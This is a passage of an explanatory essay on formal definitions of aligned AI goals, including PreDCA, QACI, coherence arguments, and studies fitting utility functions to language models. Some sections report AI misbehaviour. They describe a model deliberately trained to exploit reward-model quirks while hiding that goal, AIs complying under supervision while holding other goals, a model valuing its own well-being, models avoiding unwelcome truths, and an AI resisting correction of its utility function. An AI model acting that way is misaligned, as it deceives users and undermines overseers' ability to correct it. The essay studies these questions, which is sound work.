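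The potential harm grows quickly as the agent plans further ahead. The paper's bound on the lost value is the product of the largest reward, the largest mismatch between the true and the imagined effects of an action, and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. This last term is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 380 when it is 0.95. The second program succeeded partly because the researchers had told it which misunderstanding to look for. An AI that observed real people would have to work out which of its concepts they lacked.

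### Looking for agents in the physics

All these methods assume that the AI already has a person to interpret. If its model contains only physics, it must also find the people. The pseudonymous essayist niplav (2023) distinguishes the identification problem of which physical structures have preferences from the location problem of where in those structures the preferences are. Behaviour alone cannot show which structures have preferences, because judged by behaviour every physical system has them, and any system at rest has satisfied them. Evolution also behaves somewhat like an agent, but few people feel obliged to spend resources on copying DNA for evolution's sake.

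In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tries to identify both agents and their goals with a single formula. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences. Harsanyi's version takes a list of agents and their utility functions as given. Oesterheld starts from a world whose basic ingredients don't include agents, and derives both.

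His world is a generalised cellular automaton, which consists of a set of cells, a finite set of states that each cell can be in, and a fixed rule that turns each state of the whole world into the next. A history h is the full sequence of world states. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at one moment, and str@i means that structure str exists at time i. A utility function u assigns a number to each history.

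To decide what a structure wants, the formula treats each utility function as a hypothesis about the purpose for which somebody might have chosen that structure. Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

P(u) is the probability of the goal u before looking at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe. P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent trying to maximise u would choose this structure at time i. For a given u, these probabilities add up to 1 over all the structures the agent could choose, so if many structures would serve u about equally well, each gets only a small share. For example, disorder increases with or without Ana, so its increase is weak evidence that she wants it. P(str@i) is the sum of the numerator over all utility functions, and dividing by it makes the goals'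 probabilities add up to 1.

The welfare of a structure is then its utility averaged over the hypotheses, and the total for a history adds this up over every structure at every time:

Σ_i Σ_str@i Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h).

The AI would aim for the history with the highest total.

### A world with one lamp

We can illustrate the formula with a world of three cells: a, b and a lamp. Cells a and b never change, and the lamp is on at the next step exactly when both are on. We assume that the structure made of a and b, both on, could have only three goals. A rational chooser picks the best of the four settings of a and b, choosing at random if several tie for best.

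| Goal | P(u) | Chance of choosing "both on" | Product | P(u given "both on") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on (1 if on, 0 if off) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Lamp off (1 if off, 0 if on) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent (always 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The lamp comes on, so this structure has a welfare of 2/3. If a and b are both off, the lamp stays off. Three of the four settings keep the lamp off, so "both off" is weaker evidence of a goal. The probability that the structure has the goal of keeping the lamp off is 0.4, so its welfare is also 0.4. An AI that counted only these two cells would therefore prefer the world with the lit lamp, although neither world contains any people.

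These numbers depend heavily on the prior P(u). If indifference has a prior probability of 0.9 and each of the other goals has 0.05, the welfare of "both on" falls from 2/3 to 0.18. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures assigning high probability only to constant utility functions, which do not affect any decision. In the lamp world, this requires a prior that strongly favors indifference, and he concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

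Another problem is that the sum counts overlapping structures separately. If the world contained ten more cells that affected nothing, 1,024 different structures would consist of a, b and any subset of those cells, and each would contribute the same 2/3. In a world like ours, Ana, Ana without one hair, and Ana together with her chair would all be separate terms. How much she counts would depend on the number of such variants, which has nothing to do with her interests. The sum also includes every structure that will ever exist, so the AI could increase it by creating structures that are easy to satisfy.

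Nobody can calculate the total, even for a small simulated world, because it ranges over all possible utility functions and the simplicity prior is uncomputable. The sum may be infinite, or depend on the order of its terms, though Oesterheld suggests that one could still compare two histories by adding up the differences between them. Applying the formula to our universe would require translating it into real physics, knowing the state of every particle, and having an exact account of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree. Doubling a utility function also doubles its weight in the sum, and Oesterheld leaves that problem of interpersonal comparison open. The formula shows that one can define "everyone's preferences" without first naming the people, but the definition may pick out the wrong things.

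### PreDCA: finding whoever could have stopped the AI

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), narrows the search to agents that stand in a particular causal relation to the AI. The AI starts with hypotheses about the physical world and about what every computer program would output. To find out whether the world is running a given program, it checks whether the world would look different if the program had given a different output. By this test, Ana's mind is a program that her brain runs.

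The AI next asks what each program is trying to achieve. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as the program's own policy by utility function U, and let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The weight on U is then

2^(−K(U)) / p.

Suppose one random policy in 1,024 does as well as Ana's by a utility function that takes 4 bits to describe. That function's weight is 1,024/2⁴ = 64. By a more elaborate function that takes 12 bits, only one random policy in 32,768 does as well as hers, so that function's weight is 32,768/2¹² = 8. The AI favours the simpler function, although fewer random policies match Ana's by the other one. Like most methods of inferring goals, this one assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want, and an AI using it can mistake a systematic error for a goal.

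One objection is that the formula might assign Ana the goal of acting exactly as her brain makes her act. If she takes n yes-or-no actions, a random policy matches all of them with probability 2^(−n). Once n is well above the number of bits needed to describe her brain, this empty goal gets an enormous weight. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which describes the research programme behind the proposal, discusses a related measure that should usually rank such contrived goals below others.

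The AI then looks for its precursors, the agents who could have prevented its existence by acting differently. It discards any hypothesis in which a precursor is clearly something other than a human, an animal or an earlier AI, since such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation set up to mislead it. It takes the human precursors from the remaining hypotheses, combines their utility functions and maximises the result. It uses these functions as they were before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing people afterwards.

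The set of precursors differs from the set of living humans. Kosoy notes that it could include anyone who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids, but it might exclude a newborn far from any laboratory, who might have had no way to stop the AI. She also suggests selecting only the user, defined as the precursor with the closest two-way causal connection to the AI. This would leave out nearly everyone the schema is meant to cover.

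### QACI: finding two files

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), avoids reading goals out of a mind. The AI sends a large random file, the "question", to a person's computer. The person thinks for a day and sends back another file, the "answer". The AI begins to pursue a goal only after this exchange, and the goal depends on what the person would have answered to a different question. If the question had been "return a good scoring of actions", the person could have defined one mathematically or asked for more rounds of thought.

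The formal version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, has to locate those files in a universe described only by its physics. It considers pairs of programs, one that splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and one that combines everything else with a different file. If the world were the number 4180352 and the file were 803, the first program would return 803 and the remaining digits, and the second could insert 999 to make 4199952. Many strange pairs would also work on the real world but produce nonsense when given a new file. The formula therefore gives less weight to pairs that are complicated or slow, and to altered worlds whose past differs from the real world's past.

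Given the two files and some data about the AI's surroundings, the formula returns a score between 0 and 1 for each action available to the AI. Leake and Persson could have had it return a utility function over outcomes instead, but they saw no advantage in that. They also left open how to combine the scores from different hypotheses. The scores could be averaged, or combined with a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective.

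*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, from the organisation where Leake and Persson worked, explains why the target is a piece of data. It claims that pointing at diamonds in a way that still works after a change of ontology is harder than alignment itself. A string of bits is easier to define exactly, and the person who writes the answer can deal with diamonds, friendship and Ana. But this person then has all the power and, as in Christiano's definition, decides how much everyone else counts.

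### What the two proposals leave unproved

PreDCA relies more on its mathematics, because a formula has to identify agents and infer their goals. Kosoy admitted that she had no concrete plan for a classifier that could reliably tell human precursors from hostile simulators, and that an AI confident in its result would not defer to its users. She also described the strongest objection to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the theory on which PreDCA is based. Under the theory's "monotonicity principle", an agent can't want a computation not to run, yet many people would want a simulation of someone suffering not to run. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory" solution. Another withdraws the conjecture that an ideal agent's policy determines its long-run utility function. The conjecture is false as first stated, though other versions may hold.

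QACI relies less on the mathematics and more on the person, but it also depends on the formula finding the right files. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the method is expected to return garbage in the immense majority of other worlds. The correct cases will hopefully still outweigh the noise, though nobody has proved that they do.

As of October 2026, neither proposal appears to have led to a working system or to a proof that it picks out the intended person. PreDCA has since become "Physicalist Superimitation" and then "Computational Superimitation", and Kosoy still called it informal in the 2023 agenda. Her more recent published work concerns the learning theory that a rigorous version would depend on.

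### Concepts that a model has already learned

Many machine-learning researchers think this approach starts in the wrong place. A network trained on enough pictures learns the concept of a cat without anyone defining it in pixels. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, and one critic of Taylor argued that they already understand human values, as people express them in words, very well. On this view, training only has to give those concepts priority. The critic also considered indexical goals a minor obstacle, since any capable model can connect Ana's hunger to Ana's stomach. Taylor concedes that training on human text may bring an AI's concepts closer to ours.

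Research on the internal workings of language models gives this view some support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym instead. The features therefore helped produce the answer and did not merely correlate with it.

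Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, did something similar with character traits. They compared a model's average internal activity when it was flattering and when it was not, and took the difference as a direction. Pushing the model in that direction made it flatter more, and pushing it the other way made it flatter less. The same method worked for malice and for making up facts.

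If a model also has a direction for "Ana is getting what she wants", a designer could in principle use it to connect u_Ana to the AI's own description of the world. That would be much easier than finding her among particles. But these experiments tested features for smallness and flattery, which are simpler concepts than a person's good, and they used fairly ordinary text. An AI that searched for the future with the strongest "Ana is satisfied" signal would be optimising a proxy, and it might find a future in which the signal is strong for reasons that have nothing to do with Ana.

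Taylor's main reply is that an AI may know what people value without caring about it. Telling the AI what we want does not solve this, because it must already have the goal of doing what we mean. The coffee post makes the same objection to giving an AI its utility function in plain English. Training could supply that goal if somebody could check the results. People can easily check whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking any, but values, as Taylor uses the word, are states of mind, and no one has a set of correct answers to train on. Training a model to predict what people say they value would reward accuracy about their statements, which may differ from what they want. Good behaviour under supervision is also weak evidence that an AI has the right goal, since an AI with other goals might comply for as long as compliance was useful to it.

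Taylor's critic answered that children pick up values from examples, so many human judgements might be enough for an AI. Taylor thinks examples teach children what they are supposed to say, and that this learning builds on inborn motives an AI would lack.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model could understand what users wanted but pursued a different goal. The researchers trained it to please the automated scorers that developers use in training, including by exploiting the scorers' supposed quirks. Its training data included the claim that these scorers like chocolate in recipes, so when asked for a recipe, it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden goal, and three found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access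 to its internals or training data, did not.

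## Whether an AI has a utility function to constrain

The developers of the language model that added chocolate to recipes had not written a utility function for it, so nobody could have found its hidden goal by looking one up. The schema nevertheless places a condition on U_A, the AI's utility function. The usual argument that a superhuman AI would have a utility function is that an agent without one could be led into guaranteed losses.

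### Money pumps

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a superhuman AI would act as if it maximised a utility function. According to his argument, theorems show that an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse for it in one respect and better in none, and a superhuman AI would not make such mistakes.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) describes a job candidate choosing among three contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because moving up one rank is worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A, because moving from assistant to full professor isn't worth giving up $1,000. The candidate starts with A, and a dean charges $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B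 for A. The candidate prefers the new contract each time, but ends up with A again and $60 less.

The candidate could avoid this by thinking ahead. Suppose only the last swap costs money and refusing a swap ends the series. Accepting the second swap would then lead to the third, which leaves the candidate with A minus $20. The candidate prefers C to that, so they stop after the first swap and lose nothing.

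Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean first lets the candidate pay $20 to keep A for good. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if the candidate refuses again, he offers to swap A for C. The candidate would accept C at the last offer. Refusing the second offer would thus lead to C, so the candidate would accept B instead. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, so a candidate who prefers A to B by more than $20 pays, although refusing all three offers would have left them with A for free. Under mild assumptions, a longer series of offers can bring the loss to more than $1,000,000.

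This is a good argument against circular preferences. But an agent can have no circular preferences and still lack a utility function.

### Avoiding losses without a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports the argument's first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences obey the four axioms, but it doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve bets that are certain to lose, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem rules out policies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

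Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms, but they rely on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the dispute is mainly about whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and can't compare it with a lost wedding album, even with a dollar added or removed. It might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, leaving it a dollar poorer for nothing. To prevent this, Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the rule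 never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can plan ahead. The same rule would stop an AI with Eckersley's partial order from moving from W4 to W1 and then to W2, which it ranks below W4.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. Once the agent has given up the egg, he argues, the egg is a sunk cost, and only the options still available should matter. The agent could then protect itself only by refusing the first swap, since that swap might lead to a loss. He constructs a series of offers that exploits this caution:

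1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent gets each offer only if it refused the previous one, and if it refuses all four, it keeps the egg for free. At the fourth offer it might choose either option, so at the third it takes the album to be safe. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the album, which the agent can't compare with keeping the egg and paying $2, so it might pay the $2. To avoid that risk, it pays $1 at the first offer.

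Thornley's rule also prevents this loss. An agent that follows the rule won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, so it can safely refuse the first offer. The disagreement is about whether past refusals should affect present choices. Gustafsson's principle may be correct as an account of rationality, but the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what advanced AIs will do, and a designer could build an AI that follows Thornley's rule. The drawback, as with Eckersley's partial order, is that the AI's choices then depend on the order of the offers.

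The formula for Friendliness gives one reason to build a powerful AI with incomplete preferences. If Ana has not decided how good Q is, an AI that respects her indecision may be unable to rank Q and R.

### Describing behaviour and driving it

Even if the coherence argument succeeds, it shows only that an AI acts as if it had a utility function, and in a weak sense nearly everything does. Consider a machine that moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No utility function over the three states fits its behaviour, but a function over moves does if it assigns 1 to each move the machine makes and 0 to every other move. The same method works for a machine that answers "no" to every question.

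A utility function that can be written only after the AI's behaviour is known can't be used to predict that behaviour. It also isn't defined over the outcomes X. The claim that an AI has a utility function is informative only if a single assignment of numbers to outcomes explains the AI's choices across many different situations.

When a language model must answer with a single token, a word or piece of a word, it computes a score for each possible answer and picks answer i with a probability proportional to exp(score of i). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this is exactly the random utility model that economists use for human choices. It is also the Boltzmann formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with the scores in place of β times the utilities. A model therefore always has "utilities" for a single set of options, but only experiments can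 show whether those numbers stay the same when the set changes. The paper found that the models it tested were coherent about economic content but less consistent when economically irrelevant features changed.

A program with a built-in utility function predicts the outcome of each option, uses the function to score it, and chooses the option with the highest score, so changing the function changes what the program does. Rewriting a function that only describes an AI's behaviour has no effect on the AI. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* acknowledges that designers can build in an exact goal for a formal system such as chess or Go, where the rules define winning. The post concludes that if they cannot do so for the real world, an AI's values will depend on its training.

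### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can still measure whether a trained model's choices fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes, because some models favoured one letter when they had no clear preference.

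They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices that had not been used for fitting more accurately in larger models than in smaller ones.

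Circular preferences also became rarer. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

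A large gap between two utilities fitted to an AI's choices may reflect how consistently the AI chooses one option over the other rather than how much the difference matters, as with a person's choices under the Boltzmann model.

Some of the measured preferences were ones no developer would defend. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. A U_A with these preferences would violate anonymity, the condition that makes the weights in Harsanyi's sum equal.

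### Moving a model towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a group of people. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people discuss a public question. For each question, the model played six citizens whose age, occupation, income and other details came from US census data, with a political party assigned at random. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome with a probability equal to the share of the six who voted for it. If four voted for outcome A, for example, the target probability for A was two thirds.

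They trained on 10,196 questions and tested on 2,550 others. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions rose from 73.2% before training to 90.6% after. But the share of open questions in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so the new preferences carried over only partly to free answers.

This is the closest these experiments came to setting U_A equal to F(u_1, ..., u_n), but no real person's preferences entered the formula. The formula combined preferences by a vote on each pair of outcomes, so it ignored how strongly each voter felt and could produce cyclic preferences, which no utility function can represent. Because the training used the vote share as a probability, a narrow majority with strong feelings would look like a weak preference.

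### Replications and critiques

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) addressed the objection that a model's answer to a hypothetical question has no consequences for the model. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. That preference could conflict with the interests of a user who needs bad news, and a list of the goals developers intended would not include it.

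In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers saving a hundred animals to some other outcome, it should also prefer saving a thousand. They compared each version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's preference never fell as the outcome improved.

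Across 16 model configurations, this happened only 59.5% of the time on average. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they had understood the order. Larger models did not reliably do better, but letting a model reason before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
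| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one choice in the wrong direction out of 20 can make a whole series fail. Curves with no reversals still fitted the results closely, so many of the failures were probably small. The findings are compatible if a utility function captures the broad ranking of unrelated outcomes but not small improvements. Small improvements matter for a Friendliness condition because an AI that searches many options will often choose among close alternatives.

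A good fit also doesn't show that the utilities drive behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Some prompts named an outcome the model had ranked high, and others named one it had ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was written for chose the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

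The models could do better work when told directly to make an effort, and the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. Consequences sometimes mattered too, as the work got worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. But the models' own rankings of outcomes did not motivate them as a built-in utility function would. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise notes that language models' stated preferences often differ from their behaviour.

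The inconsistency extends to models' estimates of other people's preferences. If a model estimates that Ana would pay $300 for a bicycle and $100 for a radio, it should also estimate that she would need about $200 to accept the radio in place of the bicycle. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relations like this and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. An AI that used such answers to estimate u_Ana would need a way to choose between conflicting ones.

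### Training on feedback and written principles

Developers make a language model by training a network to predict text and then adjusting it with feedback, without writing a utility function for it. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model assigns numbers to answers, not to states of the world, and the language model does not use it when talking to users. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the reward model should not be confused with the language model's own values. The language model may learn habits that merely coincided with high scores.

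Developers also write down principles, in documents that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. During training, a model can criticise answers against these principles or judge which of two answers follows them better. This avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection to lists of commandments, because a model that has learned from a lot of human writing can interpret a principle such as "be honest" and recognise considerations that the list omits. But the principle doesn't give honesty a numerical weight relative to kindness. Training settles such trade-offs, and the result is spread over billions of parameters, none of which is labelled U_A.

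### What the relation can still require

The definition could state the condition in terms of choices. For every set of options in some class, the AI must choose one that F(u_1, ..., u_n) ranks highest. With equal weights, it must choose R from P, Q and R, and Q if only P and Q are available. This doesn't require the AI to contain a utility function. If people's preferences are incomplete, the definition can make the weaker demand that the AI never choose an option when another is better by every utility function in the set. But testers can check only a limited number of choices, and an AI might behave differently when the stakes are real.

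Another option is to compare F with a utility function fitted to the AI's answers. Researchers can do this now, and developers could track the level of agreement from one model to the next. The 90.6% agreement with the simulated assembly is one such measure. The model and the majority still disagreed on about 240 test questions, and an agreement rate counts a disagreement about kayaks the same as one about human extinction. Zhou and Ackerman's result is another reason for caution, since a model could match F on every question without the match affecting how it works.

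The condition could also apply to a future AI that does act on a utility function. A designer could then read U_A = F(u_1, ..., u_n) literally and inspect both sides of the equation. Christiano, Kosoy and Leake had this kind of AI in mind, but nobody has built one that can act capably in the real world.

### Surviving self-modification

The relation between the AI's utility function and those of living humans has to hold for every later version of the AI and for any other AI it builds to act on its behalf, not only for the version first switched on. Friendly AI was always supposed to improve itself, and a small change to its code or a badly trained successor could break the relation.

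An AI that maximises a built-in utility function has a reason to preserve it. Suppose U_A is the equally weighted sum, and the AI considers a rewrite that would triple Ana's weight. The new version would choose P. P is worth 14 and R is worth 18 under the present function, so the AI rejects the rewrite. If the designers had tripled Ana's weight by accident, the AI would have the same kind of reason to resist correction.

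Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs that language models resist changes to their values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model disliked each one. In larger models, this dislike was more closely correlated with the strength of the reversed preference. They stress that this does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. A preference stated in a questionnaire may also have little influence on what a model does.

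An AI that wants to preserve its goal may still fail to do so. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting U_A, U_A would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. An AI with a built-in utility function could at least copy it exactly, though the function would still need to be translated for a successor with a different ontology. A trained network has no such function to copy, so to find out whether its successor shared its goals, it would have to test the successor's choices or study the successor's internal workings, as human developers do.

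Incomplete preferences are even less stable. An AI that cannot compare Q with R has no objection to a successor that always prefers Q, because neither option is worse by the AI's own standards. Retraining could then accidentally settle a question that Ana had deliberately left open.

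## Whether satisfying human preferences is enough for morality

Suppose the formula worked completely, so that the AI read each living person's utility function correctly, combined the functions by a rule that people accept, and kept the result through every rewrite of its code. It would then satisfy people's preferences as well as the rule allows. Whether it would also act morally depends on what people prefer, and some people want others to do badly.

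### Preferences to harm others

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, such as "money burning" games, which show that some people are willing to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. It distinguishes this spite from altruistic punishment, in which someone pays to punish a person who broke a social norm. In both cases, a player gives something up to hurt somebody, so an AI would have to know the player's motive to tell the two apart.

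Harsanyi, whose theorem leads to the weighted sum, did not want the sum to include every preference. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he first replaces people's "manifest" preferences, the ones their behaviour shows, with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He then excludes even true preferences if they come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that the obligation to help people comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards Ben cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana. Harsanyi excludes only Ben's hostile feelings, so Ben remains a member of the moral community.

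In the running example, R wins with 18 points to Q's 16. Suppose 3 of Ben's 9 points for R come from a wish for Ana to do badly, and 3 of Chen's 5 points for Q come from a wish for Ana to do well. Neither wish affects Ben's or Chen's own happiness.

| Preferences that count | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 14 | 16 | 18 | R |
| All except Ben's malice | 14 | 16 | 15 | Q |
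| Only those about one's own life | 14 | 13 | 15 | R |

Excluding Ben's malice reverses the choice, and Ana gets 6 instead of 1. The last row follows Ng, who argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, kind or malicious, when it makes someone's preferences diverge from their own welfare. This rule avoids having to sort good motives from bad ones, but here the choice returns to R because the rule excludes Chen's sympathy as well as Ben's malice. The rule also seems to count any pleasure Ben takes in Ana's loss, since that pleasure is part of his welfare.

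### Where the filter gets its standard

The formula was supposed to take its values from people so that programmers would not have to write in their own, but a filter for antisocial preferences looks like a value that programmers write in. The filter may also exclude too much. A tenant who resents a landlord's wealth may be envious or may be objecting to an injustice, and Harsanyi's list makes no exception for the second. He notes that the philosopher Leonard Nelson proposed respecting only "legitimate" interests but gave no clear formal criterion for them. Harsanyi leaves that problem for another occasion.

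The filter also conflicts with a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Ben offers Chen money to put up with an insult. Paying costs Ben 2, but his malice makes the insult worth 3 to him. Chen gains 1 overall. Ben and Chen both prefer the deal and Ana is indifferent, so the strong Pareto condition requires the AI to prefer it too. But the filter removes the 3 that Ben gets from malice, which leaves a sum of −2 + 1 = −1, so the AI blocks the deal. A designer could apply the Pareto condition to the filtered preferences instead, but the AI would then sometimes overrule everyone's actual preferences.

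Harsanyi has a good answer to the objection that filtering out malicious preferences relies on a moral standard from outside people's preferences. The formula already contains a moral standard, since rationality alone does not require anyone to care about one person as much as another. He concedes that rational argument cannot establish a humanitarian morality and can only show what follows for someone who already accepts one. The goodwill that justifies counting a person's preferences also justifies leaving out the malicious ones. This defends having a filter, but a programmer would still need a way to identify the motive behind each preference.

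### A selfish majority

Arbital describes a hypothetical "selfish bastards" problem caused by most people's indifference. In it, 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would approve of a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. They gain so much from this that they outweigh everyone else, even under a bargaining scheme that lets minorities concentrate their influence on what they care about most.

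The project's contributors belong to the other 10%, and their usual reasons for sharing control no longer apply. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the artificial people. Denying the majority control would not betray supporters either, because by assumption the majority never supported the project.

Arbital proposed the contributors' veto for this case. The extrapolated contributors can reject everyone's extrapolated volition, in which case the AI turns to a fallback that filters out the uncaring parts of people's minds. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's contribution. The AI also removes from their deliberations any thought that the fallback or a redesigned AI might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

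This limits what the contributors can do with their veto. If they are selfish and everyone else wants artificial people protected, they can reject both results and make the AI shut down, but they cannot make it serve them. However, if a weighted majority decides, a funder who contributed more than half of the total decides alone.

Arbital calls the filter "poetic justice", since it treats selfish people as they would have treated others. This answers objections from the selfish people themselves, but not from someone who thinks even they deserve a say. It also doesn't justify the veto to considerate people who had no vote. Arbital defends the shutdown on a different principle, that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. Builders can plausibly claim that right, but it does not treat everyone equally.

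A more serious problem with the filter, which removes whatever in people would not care about "others", is deciding who counts as "others". Members of the majority might consult and care about every human, yet give artificial people no weight. If "others" means only humans, the filter keeps the wishes it was designed to remove. To prevent the cruelty, the designers would have to include artificial people, which means deciding who matters morally before consulting anyone and relying on a judgement that 90% of people would reject.

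### Telling the AI to do what is right

If designers have to make moral judgements anyway, they could have the AI aim at morality directly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered telling an AI to do what is morally right and relying on its intelligence to discover what that is. The designers would not have to choose whose preferences to count or how to combine them, and a majority's preference for cruelty could not make the AI act cruelly.

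The danger is that doing what is right might be terrible for people. If the correct moral theory required as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert everything, including human beings, into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom therefore also considered a weaker instruction: choose, from the morally permissible actions, the one that humanity's extrapolated volition prefers. The AI would shut down if this instruction turned out to have no clear meaning. If M is the set of permissible options, the AI must

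choose the x in M that F(u_1*, ..., u_n*) ranks highest.

If R is impermissible and the extrapolated utilities equal the original ones, the AI chooses Q.

Moral rightness is hard to define as a target for an AI. Arbital argues that programmers cannot just give an AI the word "right" and must give it a question it can compute. On this view, anyone who is sure that an AI maximising paperclips is not computing rightness must know something about what rightness is, and should program that.

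Arbital's own theory is that when a person calls something right, the word refers to what that person's present mind would conclude after extrapolation. If a drug made everyone want to murder, murder would still be wrong as people use the word today. On this theory, moral rightness and extrapolated volition are the same target, at least for one person.

This reply is strongest when extrapolated people agree. The selfish majority and the contributors mean different things by "right", and the theory provides no neutral way to choose between them. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes will say that the majority is mistaken.

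Moral rightness is harder to formalise than preference. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that many moral concepts are hard to formalise and measure, whereas social scientists already measure preferences and machine-learning researchers extract them from data. They add that being easier to work with does not make preferences the correct target.

### Whether evolution discredits human values

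Dale and Saad question whether human values deserve to be the standard. They start with an analogy inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill. It shaped our values but does not track moral truth, so our values are unjustified.

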